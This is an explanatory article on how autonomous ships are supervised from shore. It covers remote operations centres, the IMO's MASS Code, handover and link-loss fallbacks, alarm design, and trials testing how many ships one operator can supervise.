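# Supervising autonomous ships from shore, and the comparison with air traffic control

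## Who watches a ship from shore?

An autonomous ship, officially called a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), can operate to a varying degree without human interaction. People are still responsible for it. When they are not aboard, these remote operators work ashore in a remote operations centre (ROC), where they monitor the ship and can take over its steering or engines. In ports and busy channels, staff at a public vessel traffic service (VTS) may also be watching the ship, as they follow all the shipping in their area on radar and talk to it by radio. These services are decades older than the idea of removing the crew, and they look a good deal like air traffic control.

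### The watch on an ordinary bridge

On a conventional cargo ship at sea, one licensed officer usually has charge of the bridge for four hours at a time, often joined after dark by a sailor who helps keep lookout. The 1972 international collision regulations (COLREGs) require every vessel to keep a lookout by sight, hearing and any other means available. In practice, the officer looks out of the window and checks the radar and AIS, a radio system through which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. The officer watches above all for a ship whose compass bearing stays the same while its distance shrinks, because the two ships will collide if neither changes course or speed.

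The COLREGs then determine which ship gives way. When two powered ships cross, the ship that has the other on its right gives way, and the other holds its course and speed. When they meet head-on, both turn right. The ship giving way must turn early, and far enough for the turn to be noticeable from the other ship. Two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each, from six nautical miles apart, have 12 minutes before they meet, and a big loaded ship can need most of that time to stop.

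The officer also listens to the common distress and calling channel on the radio, and to the channel of any traffic service covering the area. The master commands the ship and remains responsible for it even while asleep. Masters leave standing orders about when to wake them, such as in fog or when another ship will pass too close. They normally come to the bridge for straits and harbour approaches, where a local pilot may join them to advise.

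Shore supervision resembles this arrangement. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, describes uncrewed vessels that navigate themselves and alert navigators ashore when they need support. The software does the officer's routine work, and the navigator ashore takes the place of the person the officer would wake.

### Degrees of autonomy, and what replaced them

In 2021, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, completed a review of how its existing treaties would apply to autonomous ships. For the review, it sorted these ships into four degrees of autonomy.

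- Degree One: seafarers aboard run the ship with automated processes and decision support, and some functions may run unsupervised for a while. The gas carrier *Prism Courage* sailed from the Gulf of Mexico to South Korea in 2022 with software steering for about half the voyage and its crew aboard.
- Degree Two: people elsewhere control the ship, but seafarers remain aboard. The nearest well-known case is the Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland*, which entered service in 2022 with a crew on the bridge and a shore centre monitoring it.
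- Degree Three: people elsewhere control the ship and nobody is aboard. Survey craft have got here first. MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026) describes a centre from which certified master mariners supervise uncrewed vessels that survey routes for submarine cables.
- Degree Four: the ship's own system makes the decisions and acts on them. The *Mayflower Autonomous Ship*, a small research trimaran, crossed the Atlantic in 2022 with no one aboard, although people ashore monitored it.

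These examples fit the scheme only loosely, and the scheme has caused trouble in ordinary paperwork. Crossley (2026) wrote *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* for a marine insurer whose members had begun to receive forms asking for their ship's "degree of autonomy". Read alone, the definition of Degree One seems to cover most of the modern fleet, since automated engine rooms and decision aids are standard equipment. Crossley advises the owner of a normally crewed ship to answer "Not applicable", arguing that the test is whether the automation reduces, replaces or relocates human control.

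The current rules take the same approach. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), voluntary since 1 July 2026 and written for cargo ships, excludes ships that merely have more automation than usual. It keeps the phrase "to a varying degree" in its definition of a MASS but does not sort ships into the four degrees. Instead, for each function in each phase of the voyage, the ship's documents have to record whether the function is autonomous or remotely operated, which person or software carries it out, who supervises, and whether they do so aboard or ashore. Even navigation is divided into voyage planning, situation awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and route execution, and a ship may handle each of the four differently.

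Shahbakhsh (2026), in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, argues that a single label for a whole ship is now misleading, because the arrangement can change within one voyage with the weather, the traffic or the quality of the radio link. One example is a June 2026 project, reported in MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026), in which the partners agreed to study a very large ore carrier whose bridge would be empty only in low-risk conditions such as open-ocean passage. Degree One hardly describes such a ship, which would have a crew aboard throughout but no one on watch on the bridge for part of the voyage. The project is still a concept study, with no ship in service.

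For the people ashore, a finer scale is more useful. Lynch, Banks and colleagues, in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, reproduce six levels of control that a European Defence Agency group drew up. At level 0 the crew aboard is in control. The other five describe a ship and an operator elsewhere:

- Operated: the operator makes every decision over a continuous link.
- Directed: the software suggests actions and waits for permission.
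- Delegated: the software announces what it intends and goes ahead unless the operator objects in time.
- Monitored: the software decides, acts and reports, and the operator may watch.
- Autonomous: the software acts without notifying anyone.

An uncrewed ship could use several modes of operation in a day. In "operated" mode, a person ashore steers the ship or sets its engines in real time. "Monitored" mode is close to supervision, in which a person watches, ready to intervene, while the ship navigates itself. But the MASS Code requires more than an operator who *may* be watching. Every ship must have a human master with the means to intervene in every mode of operation.

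### From MUNIN to commercial centres

Much of this thinking goes back to MUNIN (Maritime Unmanned Navigation through Intelligence in Networks), a research project that the European Union co-funded from 2012 to 2015. Its engineers used paper studies and simulators to work out how a bulk carrier might cross an ocean with no one aboard while people in a shore control centre kept watch. In 2021 the Norwegian University of Science and Technology opened SFI AutoShip, an eight-year research centre. One of its work packages covers human factors because, as Thomas Porathe explained in the German shipping magazine Hansa, someone still has to supervise unmanned ships. Companies have since opened shore centres of their own, mostly for survey and surveillance work. In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, Haagensen (2026), an executive of the survey company Ocean Infinity,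 describes one onshore centre running several vessels at once off the Middle East, possibly with nobody aboard. The company's larger survey ships keep a small crew, while specialists ashore do part of the work, such as controlling the survey instruments. The industry has lowered its expectations accordingly. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president at the ship classification society ABS, sees attention moving from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. Cargo shipping lags behind the survey trade. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) reports that crewless and remotely operated ships are still few, though successful trials are becoming more common.

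### Three shore bodies that look alike

People in remote operations centres, vessel traffic services and air traffic control rooms do different jobs, although the rooms would look much the same to a visitor. In each, people sit at desks with a radio and screens showing moving symbols.

| | Remote operations centre | Vessel traffic service | Air traffic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The ship's operator, or a company that runs the centre for it | A government or port authority | A state agency or an authorised company |
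| Purpose | To run particular ships | To keep everyone's traffic in one area safe and moving | To keep aircraft apart and moving |
| Area | Wherever its ships go | A port, its approaches, a strait or another defined stretch of water | Defined airspace and the runways below it |
| Power | Can steer the ship and set its engines | Informs, advises, warns and instructs by radio; the master decides how to manoeuvre | Issues clearances and instructions that pilots must follow, except in an emergency |

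The traffic service is the older of the two maritime bodies. IMO's *Vessel Traffic Services* traces it to the harbour radar that Liverpool inaugurated in July 1948, followed by one at Long Beach, California, in 1950. The service combined radar, which let port staff see ships in fog, with radio, which let them tell the ships what they saw. The MASS Code classes it with ports and pilots as a third party, meaning an organisation that deals with the autonomous ship but does not help run it.

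The aviation counterpart of a remote ship operator is a drone pilot, who also controls a vehicle from a distance. Lynch and colleagues make this comparison, using the crash of a British military drone to study how people make decisions remotely. The maritime counterpart of an air traffic controller, if there is one, works in the vessel traffic service.

Comparisons with aviation must also allow for differences in how ships and aircraft move. Lynch and colleagues note that decisions are less urgent on ships because ships are slower, but that navigators must make them earlier because of a ship's inertia. Two airliners approaching head-on at 450 knots each would close a six-mile gap in 24 seconds, while the two ships took 12 minutes. Airliners can also pass one above the other, which ships cannot do.

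### One voyage, from berth to strait

The *Alder*, an invented ship, is a 150-metre bulk carrier under the Norwegian flag, carrying wood pellets from Halifax, Canada, to Rotterdam. Its owner's remote operations centre is in Ålesund, on the Norwegian coast. The MASS Code allows for this kind of arrangement if the flag state approves it.

In Halifax a harbour team that includes a master boards the *Alder*, because casting off is still done by hand and a harbour leaves little room for error. A pilot joins them. Two groups ashore now watch the ship. The harbour's traffic service follows it because other ships need to use the same channel, and tells the master about incoming ships. The centre in Ålesund follows it to check that the camera, radar and engine data are arriving properly before anyone there has to depend on them. Outside the harbour the pilot and the team leave by boat, and command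 passes to a master in Ålesund. The remote operator who takes the watch first needs time to build situation awareness, which is an understanding of what is around the ship, what it means and what will happen next.

The ocean crossing takes nine or ten days at 12 knots, and the *Alder* navigates itself for most of it. Only Ålesund watches the ship continuously, because no traffic service reaches this far out. Governments receive its identity and position through the Long-Range Identification and Tracking system, normally every six hours. These reports help a rescue service know where to look, but they cannot prevent a collision, because a ship at 12 knots covers 72 miles between them. If the *Alder* comes upon a cluster of fishing boats that its software cannot interpret, the software raises an alarm and passes control to the operator, which is called a handover. It is called a takeover if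 the operator notices the boats first and steps in unasked.

Neither works if the satellite link is down. Porathe argues in Hansa that the link is quite likely to fail just when the ship needs help, so the ship must always be able to do something safe on its own, and that stopping or dropping anchor will not always be safe. In the mid-Atlantic, the water is thousands of metres deep, so the anchor is no use. The *Alder* needs a fallback suited to its location, perhaps slowing down while still keeping clear of other vessels.

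Traffic gets heavier as the ship enters the English Channel. The *Alder*'s approval may well limit how crowded the water can be before the software has to hand over control. IMO's example of such a limit is a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. Above that limit, an operator in Ålesund takes direct control and attends to this ship alone. Under the old degrees, the *Alder* left Halifax at One or Two, crossed the ocean at something like Four and is now at Three.

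The *Alder* is approaching the Dover Strait, where ships follow a traffic separation scheme, charted one-way lanes that keep ships travelling in opposite directions apart. British and French traffic services monitor the strait, so the *Alder* again has two sets of watchers. The traffic services watch it as one ship among many, looking for any that strays from its lane or gets too close to another, while the operators in Ålesund watch it because it is their own ship. When a traffic service calls the *Alder* by radio, an operator in Norway answers through the ship's own radio.

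The operator in Ålesund chooses the *Alder*'s exact track and speed within the lane under the COLREGs, and the officers on the ferries crossing ahead do the same for their ships. No traffic controller ashore assigns them. An air traffic controller would have cleared an aircraft into airspace this busy and assigned it a height and a route.

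## What changes for the watchkeeper when the bridge moves ashore?

The operator in Ålesund who takes the *Alder* through the Dover Strait is doing an officer's job with no window, moving deck or engine noise to go by, only what the ship's sensors send over the link. The job was different on the ocean crossing, when the software was navigating and the operator was mostly waiting for something to go wrong.

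### Dividing up the watch

STCW, the international convention on standards for seafarers' training, certification and watchkeeping, lists the duties of the officer in charge of a watch on the assumption that the officer is on the bridge. In 2021 engineers at the Technical University of Denmark designed a system to meet those requirements with software on the ship and a person supervising from elsewhere. Their design divides the officer's work among software modules. An electronic lookout uses cameras, radar and AIS to find and identify objects. Other modules work out what the COLREGs require in each encounter and plan the manoeuvre. A supervisory module checks the results and calls the remote operator when the ship needs help.

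IMO divides control in much the same way in the MASS Code, into acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying it out. On a ship with nobody aboard, the main STCW duties divide roughly like this:

| STCW duty | Ship's software | Remote operator | What nobody can do as before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a lookout by sight and hearing | Detects and identifies objects with cameras, radar, AIS and microphones | Examines whatever the software cannot identify | Look and listen from the bridge itself |
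| Check position, course and speed | Compares the satellite position with chart and radar | Investigates when they disagree | Take a bearing on a lighthouse by eye |
| Judge the risk of collision and manoeuvre | Applies the COLREGs and plans a change of course or speed | Accepts, changes or replaces the plan | Judge the other ship from a wide, direct view |
| Steer | Holds the heading | Sets a new heading or uses a joystick | Feel how the ship answers the helm |
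| Test the steering, compass and navigation lights | Runs self-tests and reports faults | Reads the results and arranges repairs | Walk over and look |
| Call the master when in doubt | Raises an alarm at its limits | Decides whether to call the master | Have the master on the bridge within minutes |
| Hand over the watch | Summarises the situation | Briefs the next operator | Let the relief's eyes adapt to the dark outside |

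Avoiding grounding is easier to automate than avoiding collisions. *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) points out that electronic charts, satellite positioning and the autopilot already keep many ships from running aground, as long as no other ships are around. Avoiding collisions is still manual, partly because the COLREGs give few numbers. They call for action "in ample time" and for "good seamanship", and what these terms mean in practice depends on the traffic, the weather and how close land is. A programmer still has to choose a figure. A ship that passes at exactly the minimum distance set in its software may be efficient but still alarm the officer on the other ship.

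One of the more serious losses in the last column is direct control of the steering. On a crewed ship, an officer who distrusts the autopilot can switch to hand steering in seconds. A remote operator has to send the correction through the link and the ship's control system, which may be where the fault lies.

### Three levels of control

A remote operator can intervene without steering. The International Organization for Standardization publishes a vocabulary for autonomous ships, ISO/TS 23860, which Neurohr, Saager and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers*, use to describe the work of a shore centre. Besides monitoring, it has three levels of control:

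- Strategic control covers the whole fleet. An operator might instruct every ship to save fuel under certain conditions.
- Tactical control concerns one ship. The operator changes its route or speed, and the software carries out the change.
- Direct control overrides the software. The operator works the rudder, the engines or other equipment from ashore.

Suppose the *Alder* is heading for a cluster of fishing boats in mid-ocean. The operator in Ålesund, who has been monitoring, moves a point on the planned route to take the ship south of them. This is tactical control, and it will often be enough. If the software keeps turning the ship back towards the boats, the operator takes direct control, steers clear and then returns the ship to the software. Neurohr and colleagues give the example of a harbour where berthing is difficult and the operator can adjust what the automation is doing or,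 if necessary, control individual functions directly.

Porathe would keep operators at the tactical level where possible, and doubts that someone who lost their ship-handling skills long ago could control a ship entirely by hand. Giving the ship a heading and a speed, or dragging a point on the chart, may be safer. For emergencies, Porathe proposes a joystick with a button on top. Pressing the button suspends the automation, twisting the stick turns the ship, and tilting it moves the ship ahead, astern or sideways. Because taking control requires a deliberate press of the button, the operator is less likely to assume that the software is steering when it is not.

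The switch between supervision and direct control can itself go wrong. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) describes operators taking over unnecessarily, failing to take over when they should, or doing it at the wrong moment. In one hazard analysis in the review, direct control produced about 51% more scenarios to examine than supervision did. The analysis did not measure how often real operators make mistakes, but the higher count is consistent with the extra work of direct control. A supervisor mainly decides whether to step in, while an operator in direct control also has to diagnose the problem and choose and carry out the manoeuvre.

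### From alarm to action

A handover begins on the ship. Suppose the *Alder*'s radar picks up a small object at night that has no AIS signal and that the cameras cannot identify. The software has to detect the object and also recognise that it cannot handle the situation. The IMO calls for every autonomous system to be able to detect whether it is still within the conditions it was designed for. This is hardest when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong classification, for example when it classifies a wooden boat as a wave.

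The alarm then has to reach someone who may have been busy with another ship. Porathe proposes a screen that opens by itself and shows only what the operator needs for that problem. In a sketch of the screen, an orange border means that the operator need not act. An icon shows another ship approaching on the port (left) bow, so that ship should give way. The screen also shows the software's assessment of the situation, the weather, the recommended actions and a countdown to when the operator's ship will turn by itself.

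Next, the operator has to work out again what is happening around the ship. Porathe asks whether this takes "six seconds or six minutes" and answers that it depends on how complex the situation is and how far the operator's attention has drifted. A bridge officer who has been following an encounter may be ready in seconds, while a shore operator who has been attending to another ship is more likely to need minutes. The operator then accepts the software's plan, picks an alternative or makes a new one, and sends the order over the link.

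In a takeover, the operator sees a boat on camera that the software has missed. The operator already understands part of the situation, which saves time, but can't use the software's plan because it doesn't account for the boat. In the worst of the scenarios listed by Zhang and colleagues, neither the software nor the operator detects anything, so a better alarm screen would not help.

How long all this may take is simple arithmetic. If *D* is the distance to the danger when the alarm sounds, *M* the distance at which the ship must start its manoeuvre, both in nautical miles, and *V* the closing speed in knots, the operator has

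$$T = \frac{60\,(D - M)}{V}$$

minutes. The *Alder* is doing 12 knots in each of these invented cases, and the manoeuvring distances are only illustrative, since they depend on the ship, its load and the room around it.

| Danger | Closing speed | Alarm at | Manoeuvre by | Time for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship approaching head-on at 18 knots | 30 knots | 6 miles | 2 miles | 8 minutes |
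| The same ship, detected late | 30 knots | 3 miles | 2 miles | 2 minutes |
| Drifting fishing boat | 12 knots | 3 miles | 1 mile | 10 minutes |
| The same boat, detected late | 12 knots | 1.5 miles | 1 mile | 2½ minutes |

Suppose the operator needs half a minute to reach the right desk, two minutes to regain situational awareness, one to decide and another half to give the order. The early warnings leave ample time for these four minutes, but the late ones leave too little. Slowing down helps much less with the oncoming ship than with the boat, because the ship accounts for most of the closing speed. At 6 knots instead of 12, the *Alder*'s operator would have five minutes to deal with the boat after a late alarm, but still only two and a half for the ship.

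After a late alarm, the ship has to start turning without waiting for the operator to answer. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships* (2021), Porathe would ask operators only for decisions that have to take effect one to ten minutes ahead, and leave split-second ones to the software. The software should always have a plan and may already be carrying it out while the operator considers whether to overrule it. It should never give up and hand the ship to someone who is unprepared. Porathe concedes that no designer can fully guarantee this, because some situations will be unforeseen.

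The software also needs an estimate of how quickly the operator will respond. Porathe's later paper therefore suggests "operator readiness levels", which would set a maximum response time for each period of a shift. A ship whose operator is at a high readiness level could wait longer before acting alone, while one whose operator is supervising several other ships would have to contact the operator sooner.

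### What the operator cannot feel or hear

Officers on a bridge notice a lot without looking at an instrument. They feel the ship roll differently after a change of course, hear an engine labour and see a squall coming. Seafarers call this "ship sense". A display ashore can replace some of it. The roll angle, for example, is easy to send as a number, but the operator has to look at it, whereas an officer on board would feel the roll while doing something else.

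Local knowledge is even harder to send ashore. Porathe tells of a great-grandfather who captained a coastal steamer in western Sweden in the 1930s. In a westerly storm, waves broke over the shoals near Islandsberg and bounced back off the cliff, but a captain with enough nerve could find smooth water 40 or 50 metres from the cliff, where the waves cancelled one another out. A chart does not show this, and it is unclear whether software could learn it, or how shore operators who had never sailed there would.

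Ferry operations have similar problems. Man and Persson report in *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* that future operators would lose bodily cues in engineering as well as in navigation. They would also tire from watching many screens and have to cope with fragmented displays, floods of alarms, unreliable connections and sometimes unclear responsibilities. These problems compound one another. An engineer aboard might recognise a fault at once from its vibration, while a colleague ashore would have to find it among dozens of alarms.

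Even a modest change in the view can affect what an operator does. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in the bridge simulator at UiT, the Arctic University of Norway, that presented the same encounter with two different views. The first was only radar that tracks other ships and predicts how close they will pass, and the second added a camera with a limited field of view. With the camera, the operator chose a more cautious manoeuvre, slowing down before turning sharply, and said that a full bridge view would have allowed an earlier and better assessment. Because this is one operator's account, it doesn't establish how often the view changes a decision or by how much.

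In 2025, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) presented a workstation designed to recreate some of the bridge ashore. According to Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design*, the university's designers and control engineers developed it over seven rounds, using operators' feedback, usability tests and biometric measurements. They began with a single screen in a van and ended with a cockpit, named Prometheus, that has a 225-degree panoramic display, sound that comes from the direction of its source, and controls that give feedback through touch. The display covers about the same arc as the COLREGs require of a ship's masthead light, from right ahead to just behind the beam on either side, so it leaves out only the sector from which another ship would be overtaking.

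The team also worked on shared control, in which the automation steadies and guides the vessel while the operator keeps authority over it. This makes it especially important for the workstation to show what the operator and the automation are each doing. If an operator pushes the stick and the vessel responds slightly differently, the operator needs to know whether the software corrected the order, the wind affected the vessel, or the command never arrived.

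The developers tested the workstation on *milliAmpere1*, a small experimental ferry in Trondheim. They report that the panoramic view, directional sound, touch feedback and simpler control logic substantially improved situation awareness and reduced mental workload, but Ocean Autonomy Cluster gives no figures for either. The result is most relevant to steering a small vessel close to shore, where the operator wants to feel present. It is much weaker evidence for supervising a bulk carrier across an ocean, because that operator spends hours not steering, and a panorama of empty water might do little to hold their attention.

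### The quiet watch

Boredom on watch predates autonomous ships. In 2018 the cargo ship *Priscilla* ran aground off northern Scotland after the officer, alone on the bridge at night, stopped checking where the ship was going. The ship was steering itself, and for a long time nothing seemed to need attention. Shore supervision makes such a watch longer, with less to do. Porathe expects a mature autonomous ship to be under automatic control 99% of the time, and people are bad at monitoring a machine that works well. Research had pointed to maintaining situation awareness as a main difficulty even before Man, Lundh and colleagues studied remote monitoring for the MUNIN project in *From desk to field* (2015).

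Skills also fade. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described several "ironies of automation", one of which applies directly to remote operators. Automation takes over the easy work that used to keep people in practice, then leaves them the cases it cannot manage, which require more skill than usual. Porathe's example is Air France flight 447, which was crossing the Atlantic at night in 2009 when ice blocked its speed sensors. The autopilot disengaged, and the pilots had to fly by hand with displays that were hard to interpret. They lost control, and all 228 people aboard died. A ship's operator usually has more time to respond, but may have gone much longer without practice. Recent sea time or regular simulator sessions might help. It is less clear which skills need preserving, a question behind an NTNU experiment that compared gamers with trained navigators.

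Automation can also surprise a crew by doing what its designers intended at a moment when nobody wants it. On 23 March 2019 the cruise ship *Viking Sky* was off the Norwegian coast in a storm with 1,373 people aboard. That morning its generators had set off 18 alarms for low lubricating oil, each of which cleared within seconds. In the afternoon the generators shut themselves down to avoid damage, and the ship lost all propulsion. It drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the engineers restored power. Porathe, writing before investigators had published their final report, argues that the crew should have had a way to postpone the shutdown, since sheltered water was only half an hour away. Running the generators on too little oil might have wrecked them or started a fire, but the crew might well have preferred that risk to losing propulsion there.

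An alarm that clears within seconds, as the morning's did, is easy to dismiss. An operator who sees 18 of them one at a time may never notice a pattern, especially with other ships to watch. An alarm system for shore centres could group repeated warnings and show how often they have recurred, as well as keep trivial ones off the screen.

The person should not necessarily have the final say, because officers have fallen asleep or been drunk while the electronic chart had all the information needed to show that the ship was heading for land. Porathe asks whether the software should be able to stop the human in such cases, and leaves the question open. The MASS Code tends to favour the operator. According to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO adopts first ever global code for autonomous ships* (2026), under the code the crew responsible, aboard or remote, should be able to intervene or override the system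 if required.

### When the link slows or fails

An override works only while there is a connection, and even a good connection adds some delay. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a geostationary satellite and back down, and processing the video adds more. If the loop from camera to operator to rudder takes two seconds, the *Alder* at 12 knots moves about 12 metres in that time. This hardly matters in open water. Beside a quay, where the ship is moving slowly but has only a few metres to spare, the delay can lead the operator to correct a swing that has already stopped and so start another. This is one reason to let the software hold the ship steady and have the operator set only the heading or position.

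A delay is more dangerous when the operator does not notice it. Neurohr and colleagues give the example of a screen that shows old data without an adequate warning. A frozen radar picture of an empty sea looks much like a live one. Displaying the age of the data and greying out the image when the data is too old would deal with the simplest version of this problem.

If the link fails altogether, the ship is on its own. What happens next depends on its operational envelope, which is the set of conditions in which its approval allows it to operate. IMO distinguishes three situations:

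- In a degraded state, something has failed or is outside its own design limits, but the ship as a whole can still operate within its envelope.
- In a fallback state, the ship can no longer stay within the envelope and has entered a safe condition defined beforehand.
- In an unsafe state, the ship is outside the envelope and has not reached a fallback state, or it is exceeding its capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident.

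Losing the link can therefore have different consequences at different points in a voyage. In mid-Atlantic, the *Alder*'s approval might allow it to navigate alone for some hours, so losing the link would put it in a degraded state. In the Dover Strait, where the approval requires an operator to be in direct control, losing the link takes the ship out of its envelope. It has to start its fallback at once, without waiting for human approval. The owner must have defined that response in advance, including how the ship recovers from it, and must be able to test it. The Code allows one ship to have several fallback states.

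The MUNIN project's early answer was that a ship that loses its link should stop. Porathe, who worked on MUNIN, later argued that it should do whatever carries the least risk in the circumstances. With no other ship within 30 nautical miles, it might carry on for a while and wait for the link to return. In a busy lane in the English Channel, it could check for ships coming up behind on its right-hand side, leave the lane, and then anchor or hold its position with its thrusters. Meanwhile it would broadcast recorded messages by radio and show the proper signals. An ordinary bulk carrier cannot hold its position with thrusters, so the *Alder* would have to find a spot clear of other ships and seabed cables, then anchor there. That is a demanding manoeuvre for software that was not approved to handle the strait by itself. A careful flag state would want to see the manoeuvre work before letting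 the ship into the strait.

For short interruptions, Porathe suggests running an exact copy of the ship's software in the shore centre and feeding it the same information. When the link drops, the copy keeps running and shows what the ship is probably doing, perhaps with help from AIS signals that other ships and coastal stations pick up. This could save the operator from starting with a blank screen when the connection returns. But the copy has no data on boats that the ship's radar detects after the link drops, so its picture quickly goes out of date. The simulated picture would also have to look different from the live one. Porathe worked out the idea at a desk during the pandemic and did not test it with operators.

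### Explaining the software's decisions

The main argument for explanations is that an operator with four minutes to act cannot work out from raw data why the ship is about to turn right. If the screen shows what the software has detected, which rule it is applying and what it will do next, the operator can check those few points and look for what is missing. Under the MASS Code, as Shipping Telegraph describes it, the crew should be able to interpret the system's outputs and verify its decisions as well as override them.

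This may take little text, as in the NTNU interface for a small city ferry that Porathe uses as an illustration. A solid green line marks the course the software has chosen, which passes behind a boat coming from the right, and a number beside the line gives the software's level of certainty. Dashed green lines mark other courses that the COLREGs allow, and yellow and red lines mark courses that would break the rules. The operator clicks on a line to choose that course. But if the software fails to detect the boat, the screen will still show a clear path and a solid green line.

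Evidence that explanations help is mixed. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies published between 2015 and March 2025 and concluded that explanations improve operators' understanding more consistently than their trust. Trust also depends on how reliable and predictable the system is, and on what operators learned to expect in training. In one of the studies, participants said they wanted to know which variables a recommendation was based on and how much weight each carried. The review also cites a warning that most guidelines for making such systems transparent and trustworthy are based on subjective experience rather than tests.

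More trust would not always be an improvement, either. An operator who trusts a faulty plan because it came with a convincing explanation is worse off than one who is suspicious of it. Experiments need to measure whether operators accept good plans and reject bad ones in time. Reading an explanation also takes time, and with two minutes left a paragraph of reasoning could do harm. Zhang and colleagues propose a system that would adjust the amount and timing of explanation to the danger and to the operator's workload, which it would estimate from signs such as slow responses. So far this is only a proposal, and slow responses are hard to interpret. An operator who responds slowly may be overloaded and need less on the screen, or may have lost track of the ship and need more.

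## How many ships can one person supervise?

If every ship needs its own operator ashore at all hours, a remote operations centre employs about as many watchkeepers as the ships used to carry. It needs fewer only if one operator supervises several ships. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, note that centres still largely assign one operator to one vessel, although the industry expects one person or a small team to supervise many. The best-known proposal is six ships per operator.

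### Where the figure of six came from

In *Situation Awareness in Remote Operation of Autonomous Ships*, Ottesen cites early plans for one operator to supervise up to ten ships and argues that this strains working memory, which can hold only about seven unrelated items. Ottesen also warns of "carry-over effects", in which an operator watching several ships in similar surroundings mistakes one ship's situation for another's.

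MUNIN settled on six ships per operator, for ships in deep water with nobody aboard. A team would board each ship for the port approach, so an operator's six ships would all be on the easiest part of their voyages. Porathe would give an operator fewer ships in complex waters, and probably only one when a ship is mooring. Porathe would also mix ocean passages, narrows and port entries in each shift, so that the number of ships per operator rises and falls during the day.

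The figure also assumed that help was close by. In a presentation from MUNIN, each group of 30 ships had five operators, a supervisor, a captain, an engineer and a relief operator with a spare six-ship workstation. When a ship needed delicate handling, its operator would go with the captain to a separate "situation room", and the relief operator could take over the other five ships. Each group had only one situation room, so if a second ship got into trouble during that time, both the room and the spare workstation would already be in use.

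Zhang and colleagues describe the "six-ships concept" as giving each vessel about ten minutes' attention every hour. This leaves the operator no spare time, so if an alarm takes ten minutes, one ship misses its inspection. Arholm (2019), in *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, describes a looser version, with five minutes on each ship followed by half an hour of watching all six. Arholm also complains that MUNIN's final report does not explain how the project chose or tested the number of ships.

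In the ten-minute version, a ship at 12 knots covers ten miles between inspections. Inspections that far apart may be enough to catch a slow engine fault, but a collision can develop and happen well before the next one, so the operator would have to rely on the software to raise the alarm.

### MUNIN's simulator trials

The MUNIN researchers tested a six-ship workstation, described in *Final Report Shore Control Centre* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015). The operator had six screens and a dashboard for each ship, with 145 pieces of information sorted into nine groups. Each group had a flag that was green when things were normal, yellow when the operator should look into something, and red when the operator had to act at once.

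In the first two rounds, held in September 2014 and February 2015 at a simulator in Warnemünde, Germany, only one ship at a time had a problem, such as another vessel failing to give way or a fuel injection pump breaking down. Man and colleagues report on trials from this phase in which four master mariners and one ship's engineer took turns in different roles over two days, after about two hours of familiarisation. Even with only one ship in trouble, an operator missed an alarm because of tunnel vision and being distracted by several tasks. One participant said they would probably miss such alarms if there was no sound.

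The researchers added a third round in May 2015, at Chalmers University in Sweden, to test whether one person could handle two events at once. In its six scenarios, one or two ships had several yellow flags, several red flags or both, while radio calls and other routine business interrupted the operator. The participants generally coped, drawing on their experience at sea to decide what to deal with first. They rated the concentration required higher than any other item on the questionnaire.

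MacKinnon and colleagues called the result on simultaneous events "inconclusive" because they had analysed only part of the data, and they provisionally kept the hypothesis that one operator can manage six ships. They were confident in the design overall. But the scenarios varied the alarms and not the number of ships, so the trial could not show how much worse people do with six ships than with two. Some of the software was also unfinished. The project rejected one hypothesis, on remote manoeuvring, mainly because the operators were not familiar enough with how the ship handled and the support system had limited functions.

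### One, three or six ships

Arholm made the missing comparison in a master's thesis at Leiden University, using a simulator at the Dutch maritime research institute MARIN. Thirteen men aged 21 to 72 took part, including maritime students, current and former mariners, and staff from Rotterdam's vessel traffic service. Each supervised one, three or six ships through four half-hour sessions. Nothing went wrong in the first session. The other three contained a breach of the COLREGs, a vessel that suddenly appeared on the chart, and a rudder failure.

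| Ships | People | Awareness rating (lower is better) | Workload rating (lower is lighter) | Mean reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.82 | 1.80 | 37 seconds |
| 3 | 4 | 2.55 | 2.58 | 25 seconds |
| 6 | 5 | 2.61 | 2.66 | 52 seconds |

The number of ships accounted for 47% of the variation in how aware participants felt and 51% of the variation in how busy they felt. These figures overstate the effects because, with only 13 people in three groups, chance alone would account for about 17% of the variation on average. Correcting for this reduces them to roughly 35% and 40%. When the groups were compared in pairs, only the difference between one ship and six was statistically significant.

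People supervising several ships felt busier and less well informed, but the study did not show that they reacted more slowly. Neither reaction times nor passing distances differed significantly between the groups, and the group with three ships reacted fastest. Participants who felt more aware did not keep their ships significantly further from danger.

In Arholm's study, everyone with more than one ship concentrated too hard on a single ship at some point, and unwatched ships ran aground or collided. Twice, an operator with six ships took manual control of one to slow it down, went to check the others, and came back to find it aground. Both groundings happened in the session that was meant to run without problems. Other participants took control of the wrong ship because selecting a ship changed some of the screens but not the one with the controls. Arholm calls this "ship confusion", and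 it resembles the carry-over that Ottesen had warned about.

Poor workstation design caused some of this. The workstation had no audible alarms, its warning light was in the corner of a side screen, and it took eight clicks to find out how close another vessel would pass. A better design would probably have prevented several of the groundings. But most participants thought the simulated traffic was too light, and heavier traffic might have caused more groundings.

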